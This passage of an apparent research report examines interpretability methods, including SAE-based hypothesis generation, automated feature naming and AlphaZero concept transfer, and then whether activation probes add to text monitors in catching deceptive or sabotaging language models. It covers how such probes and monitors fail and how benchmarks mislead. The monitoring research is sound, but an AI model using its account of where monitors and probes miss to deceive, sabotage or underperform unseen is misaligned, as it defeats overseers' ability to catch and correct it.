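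An embedding model from OpenAI turns each headline into 1,536 numbers, and an SAE learns features from these numbers. A regression then uses the features to predict which headline in a pair got more clicks. Movva and colleagues adjust its penalty, which sets most features' weights to zero, until exactly 20 features remain. Finally, GPT-4o compares ten headlines on which a feature is strongly active with ten on which it is weakly active, and describes what distinguishes the first ten. It described one feature as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

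Movva and colleagues tested the 20 descriptions by having GPT-4o-mini label new headlines for each one, then fitting a second regression to predict clicks from those labels alone. A description counted as a finding if its weight differed from zero at p < 0.0025, the usual 0.05 divided by 20 to allow for 20 tests. They used the same method to predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in the US Congress. The table gives the number of findings out of 20.

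| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam, which describes units of a network trained on the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic, which groups texts by topic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model for hypotheses | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Headlines that referred to being surprised, shocked or unprepared were 16 percentage points more likely to win their comparison than other headlines. Headlines that asked the reader a question were 12 points less likely to win. Each concept predicted little by itself, and all 20 together had an AUROC of 0.69. But the method found concepts that earlier researchers had missed. Hypotheses from an earlier study that also used a language model on the same headlines had an AUROC of 0.59, and adding the 15 new findings raised it to 0.70.

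HypoGeniC is the closest method here to a prompting baseline for discovery. The comparison was not quite even, because HypoGeniC proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini and HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, although its best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the meal overall, nearly restated the rating. HypotheSAEs had a clearer advantage in time and cost. On the speeches, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11.02 on a smaller sample.

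These findings are about headlines and readers, because the SAE learned from embeddings of the headlines, not from the activations of a model under study. Researchers have applied similar methods to language models' answers. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that xAI's Grok-4 asked users for more context much more often than OpenAI's GPT-5 did.

A concept can also predict an outcome only because it occurs alongside something else. For example, political headlines might get fewer clicks and ask more questions, so asking a question would predict fewer clicks because of the topic. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the feature selection step so that researchers can account for such factors.

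### How the filter returns at the naming step

HypotheSAEs doesn't need a person to list concepts, but a language model still has to describe each one and label texts for it. Most work on SAE features also relies on language models for this, because there are far too many features for people to describe by hand.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open system that describes features found in a model. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 excerpts on which a feature is active and writes a short description. A scorer model sees only the description and new excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features would cost $200.

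The score therefore measures whether a phrase can convey a concept from one language model to another, which is close to this report's definition of a nameable concept. Paulo and colleagues expect features without a simple interpretation to score badly, and note that bad descriptions are easy to filter out.

This can remove a feature like the following invented one. Suppose an SAE learns from a company's emails, with the signatures deleted, and one of its features is active on all of Ana's emails and no others. The explainer reads 40 of her emails, notices that many arrange meetings, and writes "polite emails about scheduling". The scorer then gets 50 of Ana's emails and 50 by other people. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same numbers of active and inactive examples to score real features.

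| | Scorer predicts "active" | Scorer predicts "inactive" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 emails by Ana | 30 | 20 |
| 50 emails by others | 20 | 30 |

The scorer gets 60 of the 100 emails right, and guessing would get about 50. For a bridge feature, it might get 95 right. Researchers would keep the bridge feature and call Ana's feature uninterpretable, although Ana's feature tracks its concept perfectly.

The loss is even greater in hypothesis generation. Suppose Ana wrote 100 of the company's 10,000 emails, and 70% of hers get a reply within an hour, compared with 50% of everyone else's. The feature picks out a group whose reply rate is 20 points higher, so the regression might well select it. The method then replaces the feature with its description. At the rates in the table, 60 of Ana's emails and 3,960 of the others count as polite emails about scheduling. Of these 4,020 emails, 50.3% get a quick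 reply, compared with 50.1% of the rest. The gap shrinks from 20 points to less than 0.2, so the hypothesis fails its test.

Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much a description can lose in this way. Let S be the gap in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − m)/q

Here m is either the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature or the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description, whichever is smaller. The smaller of the share of texts that don't fit the description and the share that don't activate the feature is q. For rare features with precise descriptions, q is close to 1. If such a feature has a gap of 0.20 and m is 0.95, the description's gap is at least about 0.15. For Ana's feature, m is only 60/4,020, or about 1.5%, so the formula doesn't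 guarantee any gap for the description.

A low score can also mean that the feature responds to nothing coherent, or that the explainer missed a good description. Better explainers can fix the second problem. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia now also has some descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *SAGE* (2025) describes a system that tests and revises several candidate descriptions, which helps with features that respond to more than one pattern. Neither approach would produce a good description of Ana's feature, since no short phrase describes how she writes.

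Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is hard to describe by the texts on which it is active, but easy to describe by its effect, which is to make the model produce words related to reputation. Its score on the prediction task was only 0.6, so they added a score based on intervention. They strengthen a feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability a scorer assigns to the feature's description. This captures features with a describable effect, but it still requires a phrase that describes the effect.

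The excerpts are also limited to 32 tokens each, so Paulo and colleagues expect to miss features that depend on longer passages. A feature that activates when a speaker contradicts something from ten pages earlier would probably get a poor description, even though the concept is easy to name.

### Teaching chess concepts by example

A concept that no phrase conveys might still be teachable through examples. The best test of this comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) trained probes for concepts that human players already had and found many of those concepts in the program's activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked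 for concepts that human players might not have.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. In each position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and looked for a vector v that scored the preferred continuation at least as high at every step t:

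v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred and rejected continuations. Among the vectors that meet these conditions, the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero. (A vector of zeros also meets the conditions, so the computation presumably requires some margin.) They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. No person labeled any position. To favor advanced concepts, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves.

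Many of the vectors were useless or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. First, they found other positions that fit each vector and used some of them to train a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves there as the final version. They tested the student on the remaining positions and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Second, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each vector better than activations from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

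In one surviving example, most players would use a rook to attack the opponent's exposed king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as maneuvers that span the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

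| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. If the 13 concepts count as separate observations, the standard error must be at least 0.3, given eight gains, three ties, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is still more than twice that.

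The evidence is weaker on what caused the gain. The student programs had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had none, so studying any of AlphaZero's solutions might have prompted them to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it less likely in players who routinely look for such moves, and they present the study as a proof of concept. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), mentions a problem that could have made the gain look smaller. In the final round, grandmasters often considered AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong.

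### Using a concept that nobody can describe

The earlier objection that people need to check and explain a detector's alarms is strongest for a concept nobody can describe. Peng and colleagues' argument also depends on a verbal description, because someone must use one to label the new texts that are used to check for a feature's errors.

The chess study partly addresses this problem. It tested a concept by checking whether people chose better moves after learning it, which required no description of the concept. But the test worked because AlphaZero's moves supplied an answer key. "Written by Ana" also has one, in the email records. A feature that a language model uses when it misleads someone might have neither a description nor an answer key, and then nobody could score the test.

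People can also learn the wrong thing from examples, as some of the graduate students in the study by Chan and colleagues apparently did. With four puzzles per concept, a grandmaster could easily do the same, and there is no description to compare with what he or she learned. The grandmasters could explain individual moves. One called a bishop move clever because it provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position. It was harder to state what the puzzles for a concept had in common, and Schut and colleagues describe their own summaries as possibly incomplete.

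Teaching by example also filters concepts. Only those that a student program could learn from a small set of positions reached the grandmasters, so the study gives little evidence about concepts that neither words nor a few examples convey. Researchers who look at features directly tend to favor those they can describe in words. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) used SAEs to extend the search for concepts to an open-source version of AlphaZero. Poupart picked out features by hand to present, and he could link them to familiar ideas, namely the protection of pieces and threats by a rook.

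## Measuring what activations add to a text reader

Schut and colleagues kept a chess concept only if studying it helped a student program choose better moves. Detectors need a similar test. Apart from saving compute, a probe is worth running alongside a text reader only if it catches positives that the reader misses, and two separate accuracy scores don't show whether it does.

### Why overlap matters

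Suppose 100 texts in a test set express a concept and 1,000 don't. A text reader catches 70 of the 100 and a probe catches 65. Each wrongly flags 10 of the other 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 1%. The reader is slightly better, but whether running both is worthwhile depends on which texts the probe catches.

| | All 65 are among the reader's 70 | 20 of the 65 are texts the reader missed |
|---|---|---|
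| Reader catches | 70 | 70 |
| Probe catches | 65 | 65 |
| Both catch | 65 | 45 |
| At least one catches | 70 | 90 |

If all 65 texts the probe detects are among the 70 the reader detects, the probe adds nothing. If 20 of them are new, the probe finds two-thirds of the 30 texts the reader missed. We would expect about that many if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, since 65% of 30 is 19.5.

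The separate scores only put limits on this number. If the reader catches a share r of the positives and the probe a share p, the share that only the probe catches is

at least max(0, p − r) and at most min(p, 1 − r)

Here the limits are 0 and 0.30. The lower limit is more useful when the probe catches more than the text reader. In *Telling FIBS*, the best sabotage probe on the largest Qwen model caught more sabotage steps than the Kimi K3 monitor, by at least 25 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the steps must be ones that only the probe caught.

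Flagging a text whenever either detector flags it also combines their false alarms, which could rise from 10 to 20. To keep the total at or below 10, one could make both detectors stricter, so that each flags only five negatives. Suppose the reader then catches 62 positives and the probe 57. If, before this change, the probe caught only texts that the reader also caught, the pair now catches between 62 and 70. The reader alone catches 70 with 10 false alarms, so adding the probe could lower the number caught. If 18 of the probe's 57 are texts the stricter reader misses, the pair catches 80, which is 10 more than the reader alone.

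Small errors in setting the threshold can greatly change such comparisons. The Apollo probe's developers reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share to 73.2%.

### The black-to-white performance boost

In 2025, Avi Parrack, Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Stefan Heimersheim introduced a direct measure of what a probe adds, the black-to-white performance boost. They compared a text monitor with the same monitor when it also had a probe's scores:

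boost = score(monitor with text and probe scores) − score(monitor with text alone)

The monitor is the same in both conditions, so the boost can't come from a difference in reading skill between two models. The boost still depends on which monitor is used. A weak monitor may gain only because the probe makes up for its poor reading, so a test of access needs the strongest monitor available.

Parrack and colleagues tested probes trained in the same way as the Apollo probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then reads a factual statement, such as one about blue whales, that is the same in both cases. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Training leaves out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe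 can't rely on whether the completed statement is true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the boost was weak, and negative on the one dataset where the visible text settles whether the model is being truthful. The boost can be negative because the monitor has to decide how far to trust the probe, and when the text is already sufficient, a score that is sometimes wrong can only mislead. These probes often flagged harmless fiction and roleplay as deceptive, which would give a monitor many misleading scores.

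Some later results also suggest that white-box methods add little. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviors, on which text-based tools beat tools that use activations. Some tools that worked well by themselves failed when an AI agent used them in an investigation. Oldfield and colleagues found a similarly small gain from a model's original activations, although they compared two sets of activations, not a monitor with and without a probe.

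McKenzie and colleagues found larger gains when they averaged a probe's score with a language model's on uncertain high-stakes conversations. Averaging helped even when the language model alone did worse than the probe, and they concluded that the two make different types of errors. But averaging can also help when both detectors use the same evidence, because some of their random errors cancel out.

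One way to check this is to replace the probe with a second text reader and see whether the average improves as much. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) combined language models to detect false claims in their answers. The three combinations gave steadier results than single models, but none beat the best single model on any measure, perhaps because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If the same is true for high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' probe adds something that a second text reader would not.

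A small boost may also be due to a poor probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes for Google's Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores. They then compared three ways of choosing a probe on ten deception datasets.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
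| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 |

On one dataset, the default probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, while a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. The mean of 0.797 is optimistic because the highest of many test scores is partly luck. But when Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate those examples, although a text reader might have separated them too. The improvement from any one probe is only a lower limit on what activations could add.

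### How much access a lie detector needs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) studies the problem from the position of an outside auditor. Auditors want access to a model's internals, but companies resist, partly to protect trade secrets. If more data could replace access, the two sides would have room to negotiate.

One of their three case studies was lie detection in four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They used replies from Liars' Bench in which a system prompt told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. They trained small neural networks on 100 to 3,000 labeled transcripts and gave them increasing access to the model. The table shows the largest networks' AUROC on new statements, averaged over the four models.

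| Access | What each level adds | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Compressed word counts for the question and reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Probabilities | Eight numbers, mostly about how likely the model found its own words | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One layer | Activations near the output, averaged over the reply | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Six layers | Activations from five earlier layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

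An auditor given activations from one layer and 100 transcripts did better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no activations. The other five layers added little, and making the networks 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The gain from full access varied by model. In smaller networks trained on 3,000 transcripts, it was 0.21 on Mistral's model and 0.08 on Gemma.

These gains are real, but the baseline was a weak text reader, since the text level was close to a bag-of-words classifier. A competent reader would have found the task easy. Goyal and colleagues kept only statements that the model normally judged correctly, and they counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer. A reader who knows the facts, such as that Bishkek is a city, could therefore identify the lies by checking which answers were wrong.

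Goyal and colleagues also computed the activations with the system prompt included but left it out of the text level, so a network could have learned to detect the instruction to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports this problem for another set of deception probes, which detected that a model was operating under a deceptive prompt but not whether it had deceived anyone.

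Goyal and colleagues then tested the networks, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, where the label depends on what the model says in other conversations. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the mean AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by choosing the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge, the networks scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

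More training data didn't solve this. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at every level that included activations, although more data helped in 4 of the 11 combinations of model and lie type. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra data fitted the networks more closely to the kind of lie they were trained on. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since some of the marked answers in the hazardous-knowledge questions are doubtful.

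Activations thus added most on lies that a knowledgeable reader could have judged without them, and the networks did much worse on lies that can't be judged from the text alone. These results are a poor basis for deciding how much access auditors need. Training on more varied lies might change the result, as it did for some model organisms in *Telling FIBS*.

### Design choices that would expose the bias

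Researchers can design a benchmark to reveal any advantage from text-based labels. Several of the design choices below are already in use, and the others are proposals.

| Design choice | Studies that follow it |
|---|---|
| Test the text reader and probe together as well as separately | Parrack and colleagues, McKenzie and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues |
| Group results by how well a text reader does on each concept | Proposal. *Telling FIBS* comes close, with separate tests for lies that the conversation does and doesn't settle |
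| Keep ambiguous items as a separate group | Proposal |
| Use different models as annotator and prompted detector | McKenzie and colleagues, and *Telling FIBS* in its main sabotage comparison |
| Include a bag-of-words control | McKenzie and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Tsatsos |
| Give both detectors the same context | Chan and colleagues |
| Give both detectors the same number of labeled examples | Chan and colleagues in one smaller test, and McKenzie and colleagues for finetuned language models but not prompted ones |

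**Grouping by the reader's success.** An average over many concepts can hide the ones where activations help, as in the invented example with 100 concepts. Researchers could group concepts by the AUROC of a strong prompted model and report the boost from adding a probe in each group. If text-based labels favor prompting as argued, the boost should grow as the prompted model's score falls. If the boost stayed flat, there would be less reason to expect a large one on concepts that nobody can label.

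Sorting the concepts and comparing the detectors on the same texts would exaggerate this trend. Suppose the reader's true AUROC is 0.90 on every concept, and each concept has 36 positive and 36 negative test texts. The measured scores would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the lowest tenth would average about 0.83. An equally accurate probe with unrelated mistakes would appear to beat the reader by 0.07 on those concepts. Sorting the concepts on half of the texts and comparing the detectors on the other half removes this effect.

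Discarding ambiguous texts, as McKenzie and colleagues did, may remove the cases where a probe would help most. A benchmark could keep these texts in a separate group outside the main score. Researchers could ask several annotators about each text and check whether a detector's scores rise with the share who see the concept, or they could wait for an outcome that settles the label. Even reporting only the size of the group would let others see how much of the original data the main score describes.

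**Separating annotator and detector.** Using different models to label the data and detect the concept avoids scoring a detector against its own labels. But language models may make the same mistakes, as the attempt to combine them for detecting false claims suggests. In *Telling FIBS*, the main monitor was Kimi K3, but Claude Haiku 5.5 both labeled the sabotage steps and served as one of several extra monitors. Having people who know the subject label a sample is a useful further check.

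A bag-of-words classifier detects words that give away the label, but the audit study shows that a probe can beat it by a wide margin on a task that any informed reader could do.

**Matching the context.** In the sabotage tests in *Telling FIBS*, the probes may have outperformed the monitors partly because the agents' secret instructions influenced the activations, while the monitors never saw those instructions. Giving the monitors the instructions would make the inputs equal but would also reveal the sabotage they were supposed to detect.

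The fair choice depends on the purpose. A company that wants to detect users' harmful instructions can usually show them to both detectors. Researchers who want to find goals that a model acquired in training could instead train a goal into the model, so that neither detector's input contains an instruction.

**Matching the labeled examples.** Researchers can put the probe's labeled examples in the language model's prompt or finetune the model on them, so that both detectors learn the annotator's standard from the same data. If 3,000 transcripts don't fit in a prompt, they can compare the detectors using 100 transcripts, which was enough to train a strong probe in the audit study.

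### The less checkable the label, the less certain it is

A benchmark that made all of these choices would still need correct labels, which are hardest to get where activations might help most. A reader can check every label in the FIBS training data, which had an estimated error rate of 0.74%, but can't check in the same way whether the math organism believed it was underperforming.

The cost of wrong labels is easy to calculate if they are unrelated to a detector's scores. Suppose the detector's true AUROC is A, a share a of the texts labeled positive are really negative, and a share b of those labeled negative are really positive. The measured AUROC is then

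measured = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.90 on some concept and a text reader has 0.80.

| Wrong labels in each class | Probe, measured | Reader, measured | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.74% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 35% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.03 |

A label error rate of 0.74% hardly matters, but at 35% the probe's lead is small enough to disappear in the noise of a modest test set, and both detectors look nearly useless. The calculation is also a reason for caution about the low scores on Liars' Bench. In the hazardous-knowledge setting, Cooney and colleagues' checking model put 34% of the lie labels for Llama in doubt. If all of those labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would score only 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.83.

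Label errors are also unlikely to be random. An annotator who mistakes lavish praise for sincere admiration will label an envious text as free of envy, and a language model reading the text may make the same mistake. Scoring against that label counts the reader's error as correct and a probe's correct detection of envy as a false alarm. Errors like this can make the reader score higher than the probe even if the probe is better.

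One way to get more certain labels is to label only what a model does, without claiming to know what it believes. Cooney and colleagues note that showing that the model organism carries out the harmful act may be enough if a detector only has to help catch harmful behavior. A record of a payment to a stranger, for example, is a reliable label, but a text monitor can often read that record too.

Researchers could instead keep only labels supported by two separate kinds of evidence, such as a model's written reasoning and its behavior on new tasks. This makes the labels more reliable but brings back the selection problem, because only cases that leave both kinds of evidence remain.

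A third option is to keep the uncertain labels, estimate how many are wrong and correct the score. A measured AUROC of 0.62 implies a true value of 0.90 if 35% of the labels in each class are wrong, but only 0.80 if 30% are. The correction therefore needs a precise estimate of the error rate, which researchers can't get without some way to check the labels.
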